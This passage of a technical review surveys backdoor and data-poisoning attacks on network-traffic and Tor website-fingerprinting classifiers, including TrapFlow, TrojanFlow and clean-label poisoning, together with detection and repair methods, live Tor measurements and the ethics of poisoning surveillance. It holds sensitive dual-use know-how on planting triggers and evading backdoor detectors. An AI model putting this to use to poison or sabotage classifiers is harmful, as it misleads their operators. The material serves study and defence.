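Attack success here means the share of triggered samples that the classifier assigns to the target. The spike does little better than random guessing among ten applications, probably because the random segments often cut it off. TrojanFlow's trigger adds at most one byte to any packet. The study didn't test the trigger on a clean classifier, but one extra byte per packet seems very unlikely to push nearly all traffic into one class without poisoning. TrojanFlow's result is therefore much clearer evidence of a backdoor than TrapFlow's drop in accuracy.

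The exact figures may be unreliable. Ten thousand samples of 256 packets contain 2.56 million packets, but the researchers extracted only 200,032, so each packet would appear in about 13 samples on average. If they created the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, as their description suggests, the two sets share many packets. The paper also reports results for a second task, identifying VPN traffic, but all six success rates for the classifiers that use packet sizes are identical to those in the table above. That looks like a copying error, so the second task adds little support.

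This trigger wouldn't work on Tor because Tor's cells have a fixed size, so an observer can't see an extra byte, only a whole extra cell. The trigger could work better on website classifiers that use packet sizes in HTTPS or VPN traffic, if the observer accepts a classifier from someone else.

The researchers tried five backdoor detectors: Neural Cleanse, GangSweep, TABOR, Artificial Brain Stimulation and Universal Litmus Patterns. All five caught the spike, four caught the sine wave, and none caught TrojanFlow. The detectors look for one change that sends many inputs to the same class, but TrojanFlow makes a different change to each input. It's a little odd that all five caught the spike, even though it barely worked. The paper doesn't report how often the detectors flag clean classifiers.

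To use such a detector on website traces, an observer would have to search for bursts of inserted cells instead of bytes added to existing packets. TrapFlow's bursts change position from one page load to the next, so a search for a fixed pattern could easily miss them. A search for any long run of incoming cells would have a better chance of finding them. Nobody seems to have tried either search.

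Repairing the classifier didn't work well against TrojanFlow either. These tests used a version of the classifier that identifies applications from the encrypted contents of single packets. The table shows how many percentage points each repair took off each attack's success rate. Before repair, the success rates were 99.8% for TrojanFlow, 78.7% for the sine wave and 82.6% for the spike.

| Repair | TrojanFlow | Sine wave | Fixed spike |
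|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 5.0 | 58.6 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning on triggered samples with correct labels | 34.6 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Removing 60% of neurons | 8.3 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Removing 85% of neurons | 42.0 | 75.1 | 76.6 |

The pruning method removes the neurons that clean data activates least, because some of them may serve only the backdoor. Removing 85% of neurons lowered ordinary accuracy by about 37 points, which would make the classifier useless. An observer could prune DF this way with a modest set of clean traces, but the published tests on website classifiers don't include pruning.

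Of these repairs, fine-tuning on correctly labeled triggered samples is the closest to the test that TrapFlow still needs. It left TrojanFlow with a success rate of about 65%. The researchers suggest that the captured samples covered too few of the possible triggers. An observer who generates TrapFlow's bursts in software wouldn't have that problem.

### Poisoning with correct labels

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) gave the poisoner much less control. The poisoner can add connections to some of the benign training traffic, but can't change labels or interfere with the training process. The classifiers were a feed-forward neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Both used statistics from connection logs, such as the number of connections of each type and the largest number of bytes sent.

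The poisoner first estimates which features matter most to the classifier. One way is to use SHAP, which measures how much each feature contributes to a prediction but requires many queries to the classifier. A less demanding way is to train a decision tree on the poisoner's own data and see which features it relies on. The poisoner then picks eight features and looks for values typical of malicious traffic. The trigger is a series of real connections that produces those values.

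The poisoned training examples are benign traffic that looks malicious in the features that matter most. A clean classifier would misclassify them, so they produce a large loss and strongly affect training, unlike website traces that the classifier already recognizes from the page's own pattern. By analogy, a website poisoner might do better with a trigger that makes the target page resemble other pages during training, which is the opposite of what TrapFlow's aligned trigger does.

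The method assumes that the owner of the intrusion detector will label this traffic benign even though it contains connections copied from malicious traffic, and a careful analyst might not. Attacks on website classifiers don't need this assumption, because the labels come from the observer's own crawler.

The main test used CTU-13, a set of recordings from a university network that includes traffic from the Neris botnet. Against gradient boosting with the tree-based features, the attack succeeded on up to 70% of triggered malicious samples when the poisoner altered 0.1% of the training data, and on 95% at a rate of 1%. The attack was less effective against the neural network, with about 70% success for the full trigger and 40% for a version with fewer connections. On clean traffic, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by less than 0.037 on average.

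Severi and colleagues also tried to make the trigger less conspicuous with a Bayesian network, a model of how some variables depend on others. For example, a connection's port affects which service it uses, and the number of packets affects the number of bytes. The model fills in values for the details that don't matter to the trigger, so that they fit together and resemble normal traffic. The generated triggers were smaller than the originals and succeeded more than 70% of the time against the neural network.

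Their later study casts doubt on that last figure because it reports that the generated trigger often misleads the neural network even without poisoning. As with TrapFlow, much of the apparent backdoor could therefore be evasion. Both studies count only samples that a clean classifier classifies correctly before the trigger is added, but this doesn't rule out evasion. The researchers also need to test the clean classifier on the same samples with the trigger added.

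Isolation Forest, a standard anomaly detector, failed to find the poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 1%, even though the researchers had trained it on clean data. Its F1 scores were between 0.012 and 0.019. If 1% of the tested samples were poisoned, a detector that flagged every sample would score about 0.02. The one-class SVM also had weak results against TrapFlow.

The result most relevant to website identification comes from a neural network that used features learned by an auto-encoder instead of hand-made statistics. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to compress traffic and reconstruct it. Each input contained 100 connections, and the trigger took up 50 of them.

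| Share of training data poisoned | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 1.3% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 40.6% | 63.4% |

The attack needed far more poison than before, even with half the input under the poisoner's control. DF also learns its features, so high success at 0.1% poison on hand-made statistics is no reason to expect the same on websites. However, the auto-encoder is an imperfect stand-in for DF. It learns its features without labels, so its training, unlike DF's, doesn't specifically favor preserving a trigger that predicts the label.

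Severi and colleagues also tested two application classifiers, one separating video from file transfers and the other separating video from chat. Both attacks disguised video traffic as the other type, and the results followed the same general trend. These tasks are closer to website fingerprinting than botnet detection is, but two broad types of traffic are much easier to describe with a few statistics than 95 homepages are.

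### Clustering the training data

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to clean the training data without a separate set of trusted examples. The method assumes that the trigger uses important features, that all the poison is in benign traffic, and that there is only a little of it.

The method trains a decision tree on the data and keeps the four most important of about 1,100 features. It then groups the benign samples with OPTICS, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of any shape without being given their number. Poisoned samples share a trigger, so they should fall into a few small clusters. The researchers assume the largest cluster is clean and use it to start a clean set. They train a classifier on this set and all the malicious samples, then measure its loss on every other cluster.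 They add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set and repeat the process until the set contains 80% of the clusters.

The owner can then discard the remaining 20% or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from the clean set. The table gives the results for gradient boosting on the CTU-13 botnet data.

| Data poisoned (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Success after discarding (%) | F1 after discarding (%) | Success after patching (%) | F1 after patching (%) |
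|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 85.93 | 0.00 | 90.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 94.84 | 10.95 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 95.43 | 9.75 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 87.13 | 9.30 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 96.50 | 10.95 | 95.27 |

Discarding the clusters almost eliminated the backdoor. The same kind of classifier had an F1 score of 95.9% in the 2023 study, so discarding lowered the score by between zero and about ten points. The drop doesn't grow with the poisoning rate, and probably depends on which clean clusters the method discards. Patching gave a higher F1 score than discarding at only two of the five rates, although Severi and colleagues present it as the better choice for keeping the classifier useful.

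The neural network did much worse, with an F1 score of 46% to 65% after discarding, compared with 92.7% for an unpoisoned network in the earlier study. The training set still contained 11% to 32% of the poisoned samples. This is a serious problem for a method meant to work with any classifier, especially in website fingerprinting, where the best classifiers are neural networks. The generated triggers were also hard to detect. With gradient boosting, 31% to 65% of the samples poisoned with them remained in the data that the method classified as clean.

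A more selective version discards only clusters whose loss drops unusually far once the classifier trains on them. It kept the F1 score near 97%, but at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more the full trigger still succeeded 30 to 53% of the time. The researchers note that a poisoner who knows about the method could mix important and unimportant features, which would scatter the poisoned samples but weaken the attack.

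Applying this method to website traces would first require a set of summary features. The length of the longest incoming burst would be an obvious choice against TrapFlow. The observer doesn't know which page is the target, so the method would have to run separately for each page. Scoring 80% of the clusters in steps of 5% takes 16 rounds of training. If each round took the 64 minutes that DF needed in its original tests, 95 pages would take more than two months on one graphics card, although a small tree-based classifier could do the scoring much faster.

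A bigger obstacle is that the method assumes the largest cluster is clean. If TrapFlow poisons 760 of the target page's 800 traces, the largest cluster for that page will probably consist of poisoned traces, which the method would treat as trusted data. The assumption is safe if TrapFlow poisons only eight. Nobody appears to have tested the method on websites, and the result would depend heavily on how many of the target page's traces the poisoner can alter.

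Severi and colleagues also tested Selective Amnesia, which repairs a poisoned neural network without identifying the poisoned data. It trains the network on random wrong labels until the network loses both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%. Using 1% was too little to help, and even 10% didn't stop the attack completely. A website observer would need clean traces of every page, and might do better to train a new classifier on them.

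They excluded several other defences because these need convolutional networks or many classes, which most intrusion detectors lack. DF and similar classifiers have both, so some of these defences may suit website fingerprinting better, including activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in the network's internal features.

Methods with mathematical guarantees look less promising. One, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data among many classifiers and combines their votes, so each poisoned example can affect only one vote. Severi and colleagues cite a result on CIFAR-10 images in which 250 classifiers could guarantee that half of the predictions would stay the same, but only if no more than nine training examples were added or removed. If an observer divided 76,000 website traces the same way, each classifier would get about three traces per page.

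### Triggers made of extra packets

In most of these attacks, the attacker chooses a change in the classifier's features and then looks for traffic that produces it. Packet-level work is closer to TrapFlow. *Backdoor Poisoning of Encrypted Traffic Classifiers* (2022), by Holodnak, Brown and colleagues, is the closest in subject. It planted its trigger by padding packets. Holodnak later worked on both Severi studies.

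In *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), the poisoner targets an intrusion detector by adding bursts of extra packets to the recorded traffic of a single device. All of that traffic is benign and keeps its correct label. The detector's owner gets the malicious training examples from a trusted source, so the trigger appears only in benign traffic, as a clean-label attack requires. The detector calculates 115 running statistics from the packets, including statistics on their sizes and timing. The poisoner knows which statistics the detector uses but can't alter the calculation.

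The experiments covered a simulated industrial pump and a network of nine connected household and office devices. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the trigger made the detector classify 78 to 98% of malicious traffic as benign for four attacks on the pump. On the device network, the figure was 92 to 98% for three attacks but only 39% for the Mirai botnet. Chathoth and Lee think the Mirai figure was lower because a single device contributed too little traffic in that smaller dataset. In a separate test of several network designs on one of the attacks, accuracy on traffic without the trigger stayed at 99% or higher.

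The poison came from only one device, yet the trigger also worked on malicious traffic from other devices. TrapFlow's trigger also has to carry over from one page to others. But Chathoth and Lee don't report how an unpoisoned detector classifies the triggered traffic. Adding packets directly changes the flow statistics, so some malicious traffic might look benign even without poisoning. The attack's success rose with the number of packets in each burst, as it would in an evasion attack. Raising the poisoning rate had little effect until the rate passed a threshold, which suggests that poisoning contributed to the attack's success but doesn't show how much.

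Chathoth and Lee then tried activation clustering, which uses the values in the network's last hidden layer to sort the inputs of one class into two groups, then discards the smaller group as likely poison. They applied it to real benign traffic and to malicious traffic with the trigger that the detector had classified as benign. The samples with the trigger appeared in both groups. The silhouette score, which measures how well the groups separate, was 0.62 for two groups and 0.73 for three, and they concluded that the method had failed.

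That conclusion is too broad. Activation clustering is meant to clean training data, but the experiment applied it to triggered attacks after training. A higher score for three groups doesn't prove that the triggered samples are well hidden, because benign traffic could form two groups and triggered traffic a third. The mixed groups are better evidence, but they come from only one method of reducing the data to two dimensions before clustering.

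An observer could apply the method to the training traces of each web page. TrapFlow's heavy trigger changes so much of the input that the poisoned and clean traces may well form separate groups. But discarding the smaller group has the same weakness as trusting the largest cluster, so the observer would have to check which group contains dummy cells. Neither website study tried this.

Retraining can make such poison last longer. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin et al., 2026) considers a detector that keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes them into later training so it doesn't forget earlier attacks. The trigger is a change in the time between packets, and poisoned examples in the buffer enter training repeatedly. Website observers who retrain because of concept drift could have the same problem if they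 keep old traces. A timing trigger would have no effect on AWF or DF, which ignore timing, but Tik-Tok, Var-CNN and RF use timing.

### Removing the paths that a trigger uses

The most direct repair in this group comes from Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. It works on networks whose hidden nodes output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. For any one input, the inactive nodes drop out and the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum. The contribution of feature j is then

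φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the value of the feature and βⱼ is its weight in that sum.

An invented network with two inputs shows how a trigger can activate a hidden node that is inactive for ordinary traffic. Its hidden nodes are A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and B = max(0, 3x₂ − 4), and its score for "benign" is 0.5A + 2B. For ordinary traffic with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, B is inactive and the score is x₁ − 0.5x₂ = 1.5, so x₂ contributes −0.5. A trigger that raises x₂ to 2 activates B. The score becomes x₁ + 5.5x₂ − 8 = 5, and x₂ contributes 11. Setting the weight between x₂ and B to zero keeps B inactive and lowers the triggered score to 1.

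Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contributions for every sample that the classifier labels benign, cluster them, and compare each cluster with the largest one. An analyst inspects the features that differ most. If they look like a trigger, the method finds the connections that triggered samples commonly use and, without retraining the classifier, removes those that lead from the trigger's features to the first hidden layer.

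They tested this on about 1.9 million summaries of network connections from simulated attacks on a small company. The trigger changed the time-to-live, a number in each packet that limits how many routers the packet can pass through. One version set the highest value in a connection to 66, and the other also set the lowest value to 61. To represent a poisoner who tampers with a shared dataset, they planted the trigger in 1% of the data and changed the labels of the malicious samples to benign.

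| Accuracy on malicious traffic | Before repair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature trigger: clean | 91.34 | 90.91 |
| One-feature trigger: triggered | 5.19 | 90.91 |
| Two-feature trigger: clean | 90.91 | 90.91 |
| Two-feature trigger: triggered | 0.00 | 90.48 |

The repair works almost perfectly here, partly because the trigger changes only the time-to-live. Every other feature stays intact, so the classifier can recognize the attack as soon as it stops relying on the trigger. The repair could restore much less against TrapFlow, because TrapFlow's dummy cells push real cells out of DF's input.

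The trigger was also very easy to find. In the clean data, the highest time-to-live was always between 62 and 64, so a simple count of values would have exposed the trigger value of 66. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single synthetic dataset and planted the backdoors themselves. Their method needs data that contains the trigger, and it can't distinguish a backdoor from a harmless feature that the classifier relies on too much, so an analyst has to check the results.

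The method would be much harder to apply to website traces. The time-to-live always occupies the same place in the input, but a cell's position in a trace has no fixed meaning, and TrapFlow's bursts change position. A convolutional network also applies the same filter weights along the whole trace, so removing the weights that respond to a burst would affect how it processes the rest. AWF's hidden nodes suit the method, but DF's first layers treat negative values differently and would require an approximation. Høyheim and colleagues think an extension to convolutional networks is feasible, but they haven't tested one.

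## Tests and measurements on live networks

Only one of the two poisoning studies on website traces, by Liang and colleagues, includes a test on the live Tor network. The trigger still confused classifiers when dummy cells had to travel over a real connection, but the test doesn't show whether a poisoner could get the trigger into someone else's training data. Other live studies are more relevant to that question because they show how an observer might collect training data and how soon the data becomes outdated.

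### The TrapFlow prototype

Liang and colleagues used WFDefProxy, a platform that runs defences as Tor pluggable transports. These add-ons change the traffic between a user and the first relay. One Google Cloud server ran a private bridge, an entry relay that Tor doesn't list publicly. A second server, in another country, ran eight to ten containers that acted as separate clients. A script made Tor Browser visit the top 100 sites on the Tranco popularity list, gave each page up to 70 seconds to load, and used a new circuit for every visit. After cleaning, at least 100 visits to each site remained. To limit the load on Tor, they collected only one dataset of this size for each defence.

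| Measure (%) | No defence | TrapFlow | Palette | Tamaraw | FRONT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF accuracy | 85.6 | 6.6 | 37.5 | 19.2 | 82.9 |
| DF accuracy | 89.2 | 2.2 | 10.3 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Tik-Tok accuracy | 83.5 | 8.8 | 37.2 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| Var-CNN accuracy | 80.3 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 37.5 |
| Time overhead | 0 | 1.2 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 3.9 |
| Data overhead | 0 | 103.5 | 92.3 | 113.7 | 105.4 |

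The observer was weaker in the live test than in the simulation, where the same classifiers identified 98 to 99% of unprotected traces. One likely reason is that the classifiers had about a tenth as many traces per site in the live test. The weaker observer helped other defences too. DF identified 43.2% of page loads under FRONT, half its score in the simulation.

TrapFlow clearly leads against RF and DF, but against Var-CNN it is only half a percentage point ahead of Palette. If Liang and colleagues tested on a tenth of the visits, as in the simulation, that is a difference of five page loads out of 1,000 tested.

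The live test resolves one doubt about the simulation, which was whether the attack worked only because an entire burst arrived at the same instant. On a connection of 80 megabits per second, a burst of 2,857 cells takes about 0.15 seconds and spreads over three or four of RF's slots. When Liang and colleagues limited the bandwidth to that speed, RF's accuracy still fell to 7.5%.

The paper doesn't report how accurately an unpoisoned classifier identified the same triggered page loads. In the simulation, the trigger alone caused most of the drop in accuracy, so the live scores can't show whether a backdoor formed.

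### Overhead on a real connection

The paper gives two figures each for the live data overhead of TrapFlow (103.5% in the results table and 63.4% in the text) and Palette (92.3% and 59.3%). The higher figure for TrapFlow is probably correct, because the overhead was between 101.3% and 104.4% in the separate bandwidth tests. Liang and colleagues also describe the live overhead as slightly higher than the simulated 73.7%, and 63.4% would be lower. They attribute the increase to unnecessary dummy cells, which a live system sometimes adds because it can't detect exactly when a page load starts and ends.

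Liang and colleagues don't give the number of dummy cells in their live test. An overhead of 103.5% with 20,000 dummies would mean that an average page load had about 19,300 real cells, or 9.9 megabytes. With 4,000 dummies, the average load would be about 2 megabytes. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) cites HTTP Archive data on page sizes, in which the median desktop page in August 2023 was 2.5 megabytes and only a tenth of pages were larger than 9.7 megabytes. The smaller trigger therefore fits the overhead better, although the comparison with the simulated 73.7% suggests that Liang and colleagues meant the larger one.

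The time overhead was small, at 1.1% for 80 megabits per second, 2.8% for 120 and 1.2% for 160. It would be odd for the middle speed to cause the longest delay, so these differences probably reflect ordinary variation in loading times.

But this result depends on where the dummy cells entered the network. They came from the bridge and crossed only its link to the client. Dummy cells from an exit relay would also pass through the middle and entry relays, which carry other people's traffic. Liang and colleagues argue that because Tor users notice delay, it matters more than extra data. At scale, though, extra data could cause delay by using up the relays' bandwidth, and a test with ten clients on a private bridge can't measure that.

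### From the bridge to the exit relay

TrapFlow's design puts the trigger at the exit relay because, according to Liang and colleagues, only the exit can both see the destination and change the traffic. The bridge in the prototype couldn't see the destination, but the experiment worked because the same people ran the bridge and the clients and knew which page each client was opening. In their discussion of deployment, Liang and colleagues nevertheless cite the live test as support for real-time use at exit relays.

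An exit relay could probably identify the traffic it wants to poison early enough to alter it. Jansen and colleagues explain that Tor Browser opens a separate circuit for each website and sends all of a page's connections over it, including those for advertisements and other embedded content. The exit relay must look up the site's domain name before the page can load, so it learns the site before the first page data arrives and can then add bursts throughout the page load.

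A poisoner at the exit relay can see only the domain of an HTTPS page, so it could target example.com but not one particular article on it. In ordinary browsing, the trigger would go into every page that a user opened on the site. The exit design also can't protect visits to onion services, the sites hosted inside Tor, because those circuits don't have an exit relay.

Reaching the observer's training data is harder. An observer's crawler would have no reason to use the poisoner's private bridge, and a crawler that opened a new circuit for every visit would pass through many exits. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that placing TrapFlow on a few selected exits may limit its coverage. They suggest that several exits could coordinate their triggers, but they haven't tested this.

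The live test also had no independent observer, since Liang and colleagues collected the traffic, labeled it and trained the classifiers themselves. They don't say which live page loads they poisoned or how they mixed clean and triggered loads for training. If the TrapFlow dataset contains triggered visits to all 100 sites, as its description suggests, they could already run the missing test, in which an observer trains on correctly labeled triggered visits to every site.

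### Fingerprinting with genuine Tor traffic

TrapFlow's observer trains on an automated crawl, as nearly all observers in the research do. *Online Website Fingerprinting* (Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso, 2022) instead proposes an observer that runs an exit relay and trains on the traffic of real Tor users. The relay can't identify the users, but it can label each circuit with the first domain it looks up for that circuit. The observer then uses the classifier on the entry side, where the user's address is visible.

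Cherubin and colleagues adapted Triplet Fingerprinting to learn continuously. A neural network converts each trace into a list of 64 numbers, called a feature vector, and the classifier keeps the average vector for each website. When a new trace arrives, the classifier picks the site with the closest average, or labels the trace "unmonitored" if none is close enough. It then updates the average for the correct site. To protect users, Cherubin and colleagues replaced domain names with codes, stored no traces, and destroyed the classifiers afterwards.

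The main test ran for a week in July 2020 on 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. Accuracy was above 95% when the classifier monitored five popular sites, but below 80% with 25 and no higher than about 60% with 100. It also varied greatly between sites. Among the 95 popular sites that appeared during the test, the classifier missed fewer than a quarter of the visits to each of 45 sites and more than 90% of the visits to each of six others.

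Less popular sites were much harder to identify. In a sample chosen to cover a wide range of popularity, the classifier missed more than three quarters of visits for 262 of 307 sites. This was not apparent from the average accuracy because one very common and easily recognized site accounted for many of the correct answers. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that the visits to that site were Tor Browser checking for updates.

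A separate test in April 2021 compared training on genuine traffic with training on a crawl. The classifier only had to decide whether a trace came from one of five monitored sites. For the most favorable of ten groups of five sites, its average precision, which summarizes precision over all levels of recall, was 0.52 with genuine training traffic and 0.03 with crawled traffic. An observer who trains on a crawl may therefore classify real traffic poorly even without a backdoor, in which case TrapFlow's fall in accuracy from about 99% would be a poor guide to a backdoor's effect in practice.

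Cherubin and colleagues did most of their testing at the exit relay, because classifying real users' traffic at an entry relay could have exposed those users. They estimated the effect of moving the classifier in an easier, closed-world test, using their own crawler and recording the same page loads at both ends.

| Sites monitored | Trained and tested at exit (%) | Trained at exit, tested at entry (%) |
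|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 76.2 | 65.1 |
| 750 | 52.2 | 34.1 |

*Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for making the observer's task harder than it needs to be. Its observer works entirely at the guard, Tor's name for the usual entry relay. The observer gets monitored traces from a crawl, so it knows which page each one belongs to, and unmonitored traces from real Tor traffic. The crawl would still pass through other people's exit relays, so TrapFlow's route would remain available. But if many people's visits already carried the trigger, the real traffic would contain triggered traces labeled "unmonitored". The classifier might then learn to associate the trigger with that label instead of the target page.

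### What ordinary Tor circuits look like

Jansen and colleagues later used the same labeling method to build GTT23, a dataset of genuine Tor traffic that researchers can request. They ran eight exit relays for 13 weeks in 2023 and recorded about 13.9 million circuits to 1.1 million domains. They kept only a random sample of the circuits and, as in the earlier study, replaced the domain names with codes.

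The median circuit was only 25 cells long, enough for about 10 kilobytes of content, so most circuits probably didn't carry a complete web page. Some may have failed or ended early. Eighty percent of the domains appeared only once.

Short circuits are a problem for TrapFlow. If the exit relay added 4,000 dummy cells to a circuit with 25 real ones, it would send 160 dummies for every real cell. It could avoid this by waiting for more traffic before each burst, but then short circuits wouldn't get a trigger. One variant of TrapFlow adds a burst every 2,500 cells, give or take 300, so that long and short pages receive similar protection. This variant would leave the median circuit in GTT23 unchanged.

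*Beyond a Single Perspective* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven fingerprinting attacks on GTT23. The attacks were trained on about 100 traces from each of 100 monitored sites, then tested on traces from those sites and 20,000 unmonitored traces. The best attack, Var-CNN, reached a precision of 50.3%, apparently calculated as if visits to monitored and unmonitored sites were equally common. When unmonitored visits were five times as common, its precision was 36.3%. Real users probably visit unmonitored sites far more often than that, so most of an observer's alarms could be false even without a backdoor.

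### Poisoning an observer at the exit

TrapFlow's exit design can't poison training data that an observer collects at an exit relay, because each ordinary circuit has only one exit and the observer and the poisoner can't both run it. Dummy cells that an entry or middle relay sends to the user don't pass through the exit, so they wouldn't reach the observer's data either. A web server could still plant a trigger by sending padding as page data. The GTT23 dataset includes the type of each cell, which would let an observer discard Tor's own padding but not padding from a web server.

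The server would also have a problem if several protected sites added the trigger to their pages, because the observer's exit would then record triggered visits to all of them with the correct labels. If the observer trained continuously, these visits would keep providing evidence against the link between the trigger and the target page.

Exit-side collection also lets any Tor user contribute training data, including data with false labels. The observer labels a circuit with the first domain looked up through it. Tor Browser keeps different websites on separate circuits, but someone with modified software could connect to google.com first and then load a different site over the same circuit. The observer would label the whole trace as google.com. This would allow flipped-label poisoning without access to the observer's files, but the attack is inferred from the labeling method and has not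 been tested.

The poisoner would also need the traffic to reach the observer's relay. The poisoner could make Tor software use a particular exit, as Cherubin and colleagues did with their crawler, but may not know which exits belong to an observer. Rare sites would be the easiest to poison, because a few false visits could outnumber their genuine training traces. On one day in July 2020, Cherubin and colleagues observed 114,112 sites at their exit, 80% of them only once.

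Their classifier would resist small amounts of poison on popular sites. Suppose c is the average feature vector of a site's clean traces, g is the average for the poisoned traces, and f is the share of that site's traces that are poisoned. The stored average becomes

(1 − f)c + fg.

If 1% of the traces are poisoned, the average vector moves only 1% of the way from the clean traces' average to the poisoned traces' average. The network that produces the vectors stays the same, so these traces can't train it to recognize a trigger. To do that, the poisoner would have to alter the network's training traffic, which Cherubin and colleagues collected in 24 hours.

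They averaged all of a site's traces partly for privacy, since this let them discard each trace after using it. The original version of Triplet Fingerprinting averages only the most recent examples. If it averaged five, five poisoned visits in a row would completely replace the site's average. The classifier might then label other traffic containing the trigger as that site, but it would probably miss clean visits to the site, which could reveal the tampering.

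### Why observers have to collect new data

Deng and colleagues measured concept drift by visiting 102 websites through Tor from March 2024 to July 2025. They trained each classifier on the first day's traffic and tested it on traffic from six dates 14 to 480 days later. Over those dates, RF identified 69.1% of the traces, Var-CNN 61.9%, DF 52.5% and AWF 37.1%.

After an update with only ten new traces per site, RF identified 81.3% of traces on day 270 and 70.0% on day 480, while DF identified 59.0% and 43.2%. An observer who wanted to keep accuracy near its original level would need more data or a better way to use it.

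*Reproducing Deep Fingerprinting*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Fung, Swisher and colleagues, reports a far larger drop. Their copy of DF reached 97.9% accuracy on the 2018 *Deep Fingerprinting* dataset, but the same model scored only 1.24% on about 90,000 traces the students collected in March 2026. Random guessing among 95 sites would score about 1.05%.

Drift alone probably doesn't explain this. The students used ordinary Firefox through Tor and estimated the cells from the size of network packets. In their data, 28.8% of cells were outgoing, compared with 15.5% in the older dataset, and the median trace had 1,135 cells instead of 4,022. Even when they trained and tested DF on their own traces, it identified only 48% of them correctly. They also don't explain how they matched the site labels in the two datasets. If the same label number stood for different sites, accuracy would be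 close to random even without drift. DF's 52.5% in Deng and colleagues' study is a better measure of how fast a classifier ages, because the same group collected all the data in the same way.

Liang and colleagues rely on drift to make observers retrain their classifiers, which introduces the backdoor. They say the backdoor then stays stable through later updates, but their live test used data from a single collection for each defence and didn't include an update. If the observer trains a new classifier from scratch, the poisoner has to poison the new data too.

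The size of the update affects the poisoner's chances. Suppose the observer makes ten new visits to the target page, each on a new circuit, and the poisoner's exit relay handles 1% of exit traffic. The chance that at least one visit passes through the relay is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

In a small update to the training data, a single visit through the attacker's relay can put the trigger in a tenth of the new traces for a page. In a full crawl of 800 visits, the relay's share would usually be close to 1%. Nobody has shown how many poisoned traces a small update would need for the backdoor to work.

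### Use outside research

Cherubin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no public study had conclusively shown that website fingerprinting could succeed against Tor in the real world. Their experiment came closer to showing this than earlier ones because it used real traffic, but they deliberately avoided identifying any real user's visits. Deng and colleagues' tests on GTT23 also used traffic from exit relays, where users are anonymous.

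None of these live studies documents a government, company or criminal group using website fingerprinting, or anyone poisoning such a system. That is only weak evidence that these things don't happen. An observer just has to record packets, so the people being watched would see no sign of it, and an agency with a working classifier would have good reason to keep it secret. This secrecy also hinders a poisoner, who doesn't know who the observers are or when they collect training data, and so can't check whether the trigger has reached a classifier or how the classifier responds to it.

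## What poisoning does to surveillance and to the people watched

Liang and colleagues describe website fingerprinting as covert monitoring that seriously threatens people's privacy, so they call whoever plants the backdoor a defender. Yuan and colleagues call fingerprinting "an effective tool for regulating and governing the dark web". They describe the observers as analysts and the people who carry out the same poisoning as "saboteurs" and "vandals".

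### Protection or sabotage

Poisoning can be defended on privacy grounds. Tor users have chosen to hide which sites they visit, and fingerprinting reveals those sites without the users' knowledge, so they can't object. A poisoner on the network doesn't break into the observer's computers, and only changes traffic that the observer has decided to record.

Yuan and colleagues start from the fact that criminals take advantage of Tor's onion services, which make it hard to locate a server, monitor its users or confirm who is communicating with whom. From that point of view, someone who hides visits to a market for stolen card numbers is obstructing an investigation, and cleaning the poisoned classifier is ordinary maintenance.

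Which description fits depends on who is observing, under what authority, and whom they are watching. Neither paper distinguishes a police unit with a court order from a security service that monitors a whole country, and the poisoner can't tell them apart either. If both crawl the same website through Tor, both are anonymous to the server, which poisons the data each collects. A cleaning method would likewise repair both classifiers.

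The two papers also conflict less in practice than their language suggests. Yuan and colleagues describe their recordings as fingerprints of dark web sites, but Rimmer and colleagues collected them from popular ordinary websites. TrapFlow's exit-relay design can't reach onion services. The Tor developer Perry (2023) argues in *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol* that fingerprinting is more practical against those services, because their connection set-up is so distinctive that an observer can recognize it almost without error and then has far fewer sites to consider. An exit relay therefore couldn't interfere with the kind of policing that Yuan and colleagues have in mind, but the operator of an illegal onion service could do so by adding the trigger on the server.

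### Missed visits, false reports and lost trust

An invented example shows how differently a backdoor affects an observer's results. Suppose an observer records 100,000 page loads, of which 1,000 are real visits to the target page. Of the other 99,000 loads, 5% carry the trigger, which makes 4,950. The classifier reports 90% of those as the target page and makes no other mistakes. (The 90% is an assumption, since the main TrapFlow results don't include this figure.)

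The observer then receives 4,455 false reports of the target page. Even if the classifier recognizes all 1,000 real visits, only 1,000 of the 5,455 reports, about 18%, are true.

The effect on other monitored pages is much smaller. If one of them receives 2,000 of the loads, the trigger appears in 100 of these and the classifier reports 90 of them as the target page, so the observer misses 4.5% of the visits. The trigger hides those 90 visits completely, which protects privacy and hinders an investigator looking for individual visits, but an observer measuring total traffic to the page would hardly notice.

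The share of true reports also depends on how popular the target page is. The next table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Real visits to the target page, out of 100,000 loads | False reports | Share of reports that are true (%) |
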